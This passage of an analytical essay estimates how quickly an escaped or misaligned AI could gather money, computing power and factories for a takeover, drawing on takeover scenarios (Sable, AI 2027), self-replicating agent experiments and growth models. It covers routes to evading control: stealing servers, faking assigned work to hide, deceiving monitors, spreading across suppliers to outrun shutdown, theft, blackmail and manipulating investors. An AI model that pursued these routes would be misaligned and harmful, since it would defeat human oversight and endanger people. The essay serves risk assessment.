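The essay also considers an AI that starts with almost nothing. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, much of the world's computing power would be available to any AI that escaped. Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere". An escaped AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit human helpers and rent more machines while looking like an ordinary trading firm.

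Stolen computing power would help an AI a great deal at this stage. By Karnofsky's estimate of running costs, 260 H100s could run 2,600 copies, which together would do 50 years of work in a week. Renting those chips would cost about $131,000 a week, so an AI that broke into them could put off earning that money at least until someone noticed.

Karnofsky expects people to try to shut such AIs down. He argues that the AIs could find safety on property that human allies rented for them, or hide on a company's servers by faking the work they were supposed to do. He presents these as possible routes and doesn't estimate how often they would fail. Shulman also advised on this essay, so it and the hedge fund analogy are not fully independent.

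According to Cold Takes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a more capable AI in his book *Superintelligence*. It has "cognitive superpowers" and can hack software across the world, manipulate people, and quickly generate vast wealth for itself or its allies. These abilities are a reason to doubt that human records set an upper limit, but the description doesn't include a sum or a number of months, so it can't be used to estimate a different limit.

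### Growth across a whole economy

Some estimates give growth rates, but for entire industries rather than a single AI. In a simple example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of all factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, which means it doubles about every 2.5 years. A millionfold increase would take about 50 years.

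The same work suggests that growth could eventually speed up to doubling times of days or weeks, because some living things copy themselves that quickly. If factories doubled every week, they would increase a millionfold in 20 weeks. These organisms show that physics allows fast copying, but factories, unlike bacteria, need building permits and a supply of advanced chips. An AI would benefit from such growth only to the extent that it controlled some of the factories.

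*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers an AI that drains resources from the economy around it. In its model, the economy's stock of general capital K changes at the rate

dK/dt = Y − C − X − δK

where Y is output, C is what people consume, X is what AI systems extract for themselves, and δK is the capital that wears out. Suppose that output is 100, consumption is 75 and wear is 15. Without extraction, the capital stock grows by 10 a year. If AI systems take 10, it stops growing, and if they take more, the economy that feeds them starts to shrink.

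People might not notice the drain at first, because measured output could rise rapidly while AI systems traded with one another and filed automated lawsuits. It would therefore be harder to see in national statistics than in the records of banks or cloud providers. The equation doesn't show how fast X could grow from nothing.

### Agents that pay for their own servers

The most explicit recent numbers come from much smaller systems. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and holds a bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it decides whether to extend its lease, rent a second server for a copy of itself, or send its remaining money to a richer copy before its lease runs out. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the real program in a simulated market, where each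 server cost €98 for 30 days.

In one test, the first copy started with €10,000 and had no further income. The program spread to 33 servers in 25 days, doubling every five days, and the last server expired on day 153. The same €10,000 could have kept a single server running for more than eight years. The growth in copies during the first 25 days was therefore a misleading sign of success, because each new server used up the money faster.

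A second test started with about €1,000 and gave the servers simulated income. The fleet doubled roughly every ten days, reaching about 70 servers by day 60, and then stayed between 40 and 80 because the test computer couldn't handle more. A fleet that kept doubling at the earlier rate would grow a millionfold in less than seven months.

But this growth rate depends on the income that Dogariu and Pouwelse chose. They set it at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed to arrive. They also raised the total as the fleet grew, so that each server kept earning about the same. Real customers wouldn't spend more just because there were more servers. A customer would also have to pay about €241 a month to store a terabyte, around ten times the usual commercial price. The fleet could charge this only for material that other companies refused to host.

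In the simulation, each copy inherited, with small changes, a rule for how much money to keep in reserve. Copies that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50 per cent faster while income was flowing. Those with larger reserves didn't survive better when income stopped, probably because the pauses were short. If a population of AIs grew through a long boom, copies with small reserves might come to dominate it and then suffer badly in a long slump.

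Agents in the real economy have earned far less. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on several current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents started with a balance of $600 and had to earn money to keep running. None earned enough before the balance ran out, and after that the researchers supported them with $15 a day. No agent earned any income for itself until day 85, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, a third of the daily allowance.

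Masumori and colleagues attribute the poor results to both the agents and their environment. Websites required phone numbers and tests designed to keep out bots, and some ways of making money turned out to be scams. The agents were much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding profitable ones themselves. But they weren't trying to maximise profit (one composed more than a thousand pieces of music), so an agent focused on profit might have earned more.

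Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, lets agents pay for their computing by issuing tokens. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two offspring once its token reaches a fully diluted valuation of 500,000, presumably in dollars. This valuation is market capitalization plus the value of tokens not yet issued, and like market capitalization, it is a very poor indicator of how much computing the agent can afford. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some lines of Spore.fun agents survived and others died out, but gives no rate of return.

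Several other papers discuss whether agents could support themselves but don't estimate how rich those agents might become. Qu and colleagues call self-supporting agents a near-term possibility and argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, since an agent can easily exchange it for goods and services. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They find that people have hardly begun to combine AI and cryptocurrency in useful ways, and that researchers still need to find out which possible dangers, such as unstoppable agents, are realistic.

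### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Start | Rate | Ceiling | Time | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue hedge fund employee | $100 million against $1 trillion | relative position doubles yearly | none | 13 years to catch up | none |
| The same with ordinary returns | $100 million against $1 trillion | 10% a year against 5% | none | 198 years to catch up | none |
| Sale of an AI's weights | a model that cost $1 trillion to train | one sale for $50 billion to $750 billion | the market for the model | not given | law and distrust reduce the buyer's sales |
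| Copies on the training computers | 300 million copies for a year | not given | not given | not given | discussed without numbers |
| Automated factories | a whole industry | doubles every 2.5 years | none | 50 years for a millionfold rise | none |
| EternalSeedBox without income | €10,000 | money only shrinks | the starting money | nothing left after 153 days | none |
| EternalSeedBox with simulated income | about €1,000 | servers double every 10 days | the test computer | 60 days to reach 70 servers | none |
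| OpenLife's agents | $600 | $5 earned in 85 days | not reached | never covered their costs | real websites' barriers and scams |

The growth rates in the table range from almost nothing to a doubling every ten days, mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about income. Only OpenLife measured what agents could earn from strangers. Its result is close to zero, but it used models that were already behind the best ones by late 2026.

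None of the calculations of growth includes an opponent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gathering resources can take time and provoke responses that make the resources less valuable, and that a proper calculation has to include these effects. A simple way to start is with the condition from Qu and colleagues that new copies must appear faster than others can remove them. If the number of servers would otherwise double in a time T, and opponents shut each one down after an average time L, the number keeps growing only if

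L > T / ln 2

or about 1.44 times the doubling time. A fleet that doubles every ten days can keep growing if its servers last more than about two weeks. One that doubles every three months needs them to last more than four months, which gives banks, cloud providers and the police much longer to act.

This condition assumes that opponents find servers one at a time. EternalSeedBox rents all its servers through one marketplace, and every copy takes its updates from one code repository, so a single company or someone with a stolen password could stop the whole fleet. To avoid this, an AI would have to use many suppliers and keep its copies more independent, which would make it harder for them to pool money.

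## Could money be gathered fast enough for a rapid takeover?

To turn $1,000 into $1 billion in three months, an AI would have to double its money every 4.6 days. No company or fund is known to have sustained a pace close to that. But an AI that stole or was given a large sum would need far fewer doublings, and in some accounts of a fast takeover, the AI needs only a few million dollars or uses other people's money.

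| Deadline | Doubling time needed from $1,000 | Doubling time needed from $100 million | Human record for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.6 days | 27 days | only token prices, for a few days |
| 1 year | 18 days | 110 days | Claude Code's revenue in its first six months, about 18 days |
| 5 years | 92 days | 18 months | revenue of Cursor (73 days) and Anthropic (103 days) |
| 10 years | 6 months | 3 years | Anthropic's spending, 5 to 6 months |
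| 20 years | 1 year | 6 years | Medallion fund, 16 months |

Turning $1,000 into $1 billion in five years would require growing roughly as fast as Cursor and Anthropic, but their rates are for revenue, not wealth. The Claude Code figure assumes that it started with $1 million in revenue.

### What takeover scenarios use money for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable steals its own weights and gets the use of 2,000 AI chips through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity. It also secretly replaces a smaller model that its developer is about to release. Copies of that model then spend two months quietly gathering resources by running scams and taking remote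 freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to pass the interviews.

After another three months, Sable treats rival AIs as its main threat. It sabotages their developers and then causes a pandemic. Within six months of the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, but Sable doesn't become superintelligent until three years after its escape. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations, not predictions.

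In AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development, money matters later in the takeover. In the darker ending, a company has a misaligned AI called Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that wins the trust of the company and the US government, and by the end of December humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control. The large investment comes only in 2028, when Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into special economic zones where Agent-5 directs the building of factories and robots. The AIs kill nearly everyone in mid-2030.

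In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems that seek influence spend years making themselves useful. They earn money for themselves and their owners, give sensible advice and appear harmless. Investors still own profitable companies on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have an effect. Eventually people depend so heavily on automated systems that they couldn't recover if many failed together. A war or cyberattack could then set off a rapid loss of control.

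Christiano's scenario combines slow accumulation with a sudden takeover. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this to a revolution in which the rebels avoid hopeless early attacks and wait until they can win together. An AI that can wait might have ten years to gather money that it uses in a week, so a fast takeover doesn't necessarily require getting rich quickly.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over the economy without any AI planning a takeover. They note that about 60 per cent of US output pays for labour and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI replaced workers, wages would no longer fund most of that spending. Companies that kept humans in charge of investment and purchasing would lose out to companies that didn't. People might remain comfortable as they lost influence, or they might eventually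 be unable to afford land and energy.

Gathering enough money could take a long time. If AI systems directed 1 per cent of the world's capital, and that capital grew 10 per cent a year faster than the rest, they would direct half of all capital after about 48 years. If their capital doubled every year relative to the rest, it would take less than seven years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people more time to notice what was happening and respond.

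| Scenario | Time allowed | Where the resources come from | What they are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | over five months before the pandemic | theft, fraud and paid work | chips, human helpers and access to laboratories |
| AI 2027 | about three months to lose control, then two and a half years | the developer's computers, then investors | robots and factories |
| *What failure looks like* | probably years, then a sudden breakdown | useful services | influence |
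| *Gradual Disempowerment* | no fixed period | the ordinary economy | whatever AI-run businesses and governments pursue |

### Is earning money too slow?

The best argument that money could not be gathered fast enough is the delay between spending it and getting it back. If an AI pays its costs at the start of a month and its customers pay at the end, each dollar spent must bring in about $94 for its money to double every 4.6 days. With weekly payment, each dollar must bring in $2.88. A copy that earns $5 an hour on a chip rented for $3.92 brings in only $1.28 per dollar of rent, so to double that fast, its customers would have to pay within about a day and a half.

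Greater intelligence might raise the return on each dollar, but it wouldn't make customers pay sooner. Trading avoids this delay because a trader can buy and sell within seconds. But each trading strategy can use only a limited amount of money, so an AI would have to find much larger ones every few days.

The last doubling is the hardest. Going from $500 million to $1 billion in 4.6 days means gaining an average of $109 million a day. Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter averaged about $11 million a day. Even theft would struggle to reach the required rate, since all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 combined averaged only about $9 million a day.

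These comparisons rule out the three-month deadline much more convincingly than the one-year one. An AI with a product nobody else could make might beat Claude Code's growth, but selling the product widely would make it hard for the AI to stay hidden. The argument also depends on the AI starting with almost nothing and needing to reach $1 billion, and both assumptions could be wrong.

### What would a windfall change?

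An AI that acquired $100 million in a single theft or sale would need only 3.3 more doublings to reach $1 billion. To get there within a year, its money could grow slightly more slowly than Anthropic's revenue did. To get there within three months, it would still have to double its money every 27 days, and preparing the theft or sale would use up some of that time. If the preparation took two months, the AI would have to double its money every nine days in the remaining month.

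The windfall would therefore have to supply nearly all the money for a takeover within months. The sale Xu and Shulman describe, of a trillion-dollar model for at least $50 billion, would be more than enough if a buyer existed and paid promptly. Pattern, a commenter on their post, suggests that an AI could instead break into computers, copy and delete the data, and sell it back to its owners. But ransomware gangs together take in only about $1 billion a year, so an AI would have to find much richer victims or persuade more victims to pay.

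A theft could also fail. Suppose an AI has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at a large theft and can try once every two weeks. If failures have no consequences, it has an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down, that falls to 40 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why an AI in a hurry might make only a few, carefully chosen attempts.

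Getting other people to hand over their money could be faster still. Hoagy, who criticised the 13-year estimate, notes that money can move between managers much faster than it grows. He cites the investment company BlackRock and suggests studying how large index funds gathered trillions of dollars with only small advantages over their competitors. But BlackRock's clients could withdraw their money if they learned an AI was using it for its own ends.

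In AI 2027, investors give Agent-5 much more freedom. They pay for factories that it designs and directs because they expect a profit. Agent-5 gets this money because it has already won the trust of the government and its developer, rather than using money to win their trust.

### Could an AI take control without much money?

Renting Sable's 2,000 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1 million a week, or about $22 million over five months, which is 2 per cent of $1 billion. If Sable diverted the chips from someone else's server farm, it would pay nothing.

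Karnofsky's estimate of running costs implies that the same chips could run about 20,000 copies of a human-level AI. Working around the clock, the copies would put in as many hours as roughly 80,000 full-time employees. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a "relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could house a huge population of AIs that recruit allies, earn money, develop weapons and break into computer systems.

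In AI 2027, the AI doesn't have to rent chips because its developer runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, on its own computers. Agent-5 gains political influence by giving good advice and doing favours, and perhaps occasionally by blackmail. This part of the scenario is meant to make sense even if Agent-5 is only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

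This is a strong argument against using wealth to decide whether an AI is dangerous. Other commenters on Xu and Shulman's post make a similar objection, but AI 2027 describes how an AI could gain control without owning anything. However, this route depends on difficult steps. A committee has to overlook evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and Agent-4's successor has to deceive the systems that monitor it. An AI that couldn't manage this might still need money for independent computers and helpers.

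Even after taking control, an AI would need people or robots to run power stations and replace broken chips. Sable designs its virus so that it can choose whom to save, and factories then produce robots to replace the workers who die. In AI 2027, humans have probably lost control two and a half years before the AIs kill them, and the AIs use that time to build an enormous robot industry. An AI might therefore need little money to seize power but an entire industrial economy to survive afterwards without human workers.

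### What if AI speeds up the whole economy?

If AI makes the entire economy grow faster, past growth rates may be too low to use as a guide. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages of such growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them in fully automated factories, and eventually machines build things at a very small scale.

*The industrial explosion* estimates that in the first stage, individual workers become about twice as productive, better management triples output, and people who lose office jobs double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output 12-fold, rounded to about tenfold, within a few years. Robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology, if AI could do all the mental work.

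Suppose economic output grows tenfold in three years and then doubles every year. That would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but an AI that started with $1,000 and whose wealth only kept pace with the economy would take almost 20 years to reach $1 billion.

Economic growth could add to an AI's own advantage. If an AI would otherwise double its money four times a year, an economy that doubled every year would add a fifth doubling, and the AI would reach $1 billion in four years instead of five. But such an economy would grow by only 19 per cent in three months, so it would hardly help an AI that had to get rich in that time.

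AI 2027 also assumes a robot economy that doubles about once a year, or somewhat faster if it trades with the human economy. For comparison, it notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This helps show how fast heavy industry can work, but a car factory doesn't produce the specialised machines and chips needed for another car factory.

The main objection to such forecasts is that progress in some kinds of work doesn't remove the need for others. A factory that designs robots instantly still has to wait for their motors. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which these "weak links" slow growth even after AI has automated much of the production of goods and ideas.

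*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit in research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, then even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human research labour and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and no task can make up for any other (σ = 0), capacity is at most ten times what people could achieve alone. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. At 99 per cent automation, the limit is 100 times if σ is 0 and 10,000 times if σ is 0.5.

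The objection doesn't necessarily rule out a long period of fast growth, since even a 100-fold increase is more than six doublings. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* weighed nine arguments against very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that nobody should yet be highly confident that such growth will happen. It left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would matter.

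Better software might help a newcomer more than economic growth would, because it lets the same chips do more work. After ten doublings in efficiency, Sable's 2,000 chips could do what two million do now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that software progress could keep speeding up once AI does all the research, provided that a number called r is above 1, meaning that growth in AI research labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. The paper cites estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and concludes that present systems haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting closer.

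A small operator might still fall behind, because researchers also need chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says this could limit progress if experiments and AI labour can't easily replace each other. AI 2027 assumes a similar limit. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they lack enough computing power to test their ideas. An AI with 2,000 chips would have far less computing power for experiments.

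Faster progress would also benefit the AI's rivals. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that even if the first human-level AI cost as much as a human worker, the same work would cost a fraction of that within a year. That would help an AI that buys computing power to do its own work, but one that sells its labour would have to keep cutting its price.

### How long does money take to become chips, power and factories?

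An AI with $1 billion may not yet have what that money can buy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks in AI research, such as computing power, from bottlenecks in using AI to change the economy, such as factory construction and regulation. The second kind affects an AI even after it has earned enough money.

| Resource | Time before the AI can use it | What extra money can do |
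|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | minutes if a provider has spare ones, much longer in a shortage | outbid other customers |
| An existing US company costing over $133.9 million | normally at least 30 days after notifying the authorities | little, because the law sets the wait |
| A new gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction | build at several sites at once |
| A robot factory that copies itself | about a year, if AI can do all the mental work | convert existing factories |

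The data centre times, from Epoch AI's 2025 survey, leave out the time needed to find land, get permits and arrange a grid connection before construction starts. The robot factory time is an estimate for future technology, since no such factory exists.

A short deadline also means the AI must rent more chips at once. A billion dollars would rent 38,000 H100s for a year, but to spend it in three months, the AI would need about 152,000, or 1 per cent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by late 2025. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, it would have to persuade other customers to give up their chips.

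Economists call the extra cost of expanding quickly an adjustment cost. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes these costs because investment can't instantly become working equipment. An AI might pay builders to work at night and offer suppliers a bonus for moving its order forward, but it would still have to wait for a power station to be finished before using its electricity.

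When construction takes a long time, earning money faster makes little difference. If an AI takes three months to earn $1 billion and another year to build a data centre, it needs 15 months. Earning the money twice as fast would save only six weeks. A well-known company could shorten the wait by ordering equipment before it had all the money, but an unknown buyer probably couldn't.

Governments could remove some of the delay. In AI 2027, the United States and China waive regulations in their special economic zones, and factories there produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The scenario compares this to the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. A hidden AI couldn't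 easily do this, since it would need the factories' owners, and probably governments, to cooperate.

Hiring people is much faster than building factories. A billion dollars would pay 40,000 people $25,000 each for three months of work, and some could start within days. Sable uses human helpers to run social media accounts, provide space for robots and get access to biological laboratories. Most workers wouldn't need to know they were working for an AI, but an operation with 40,000 of them would be very hard to hide.
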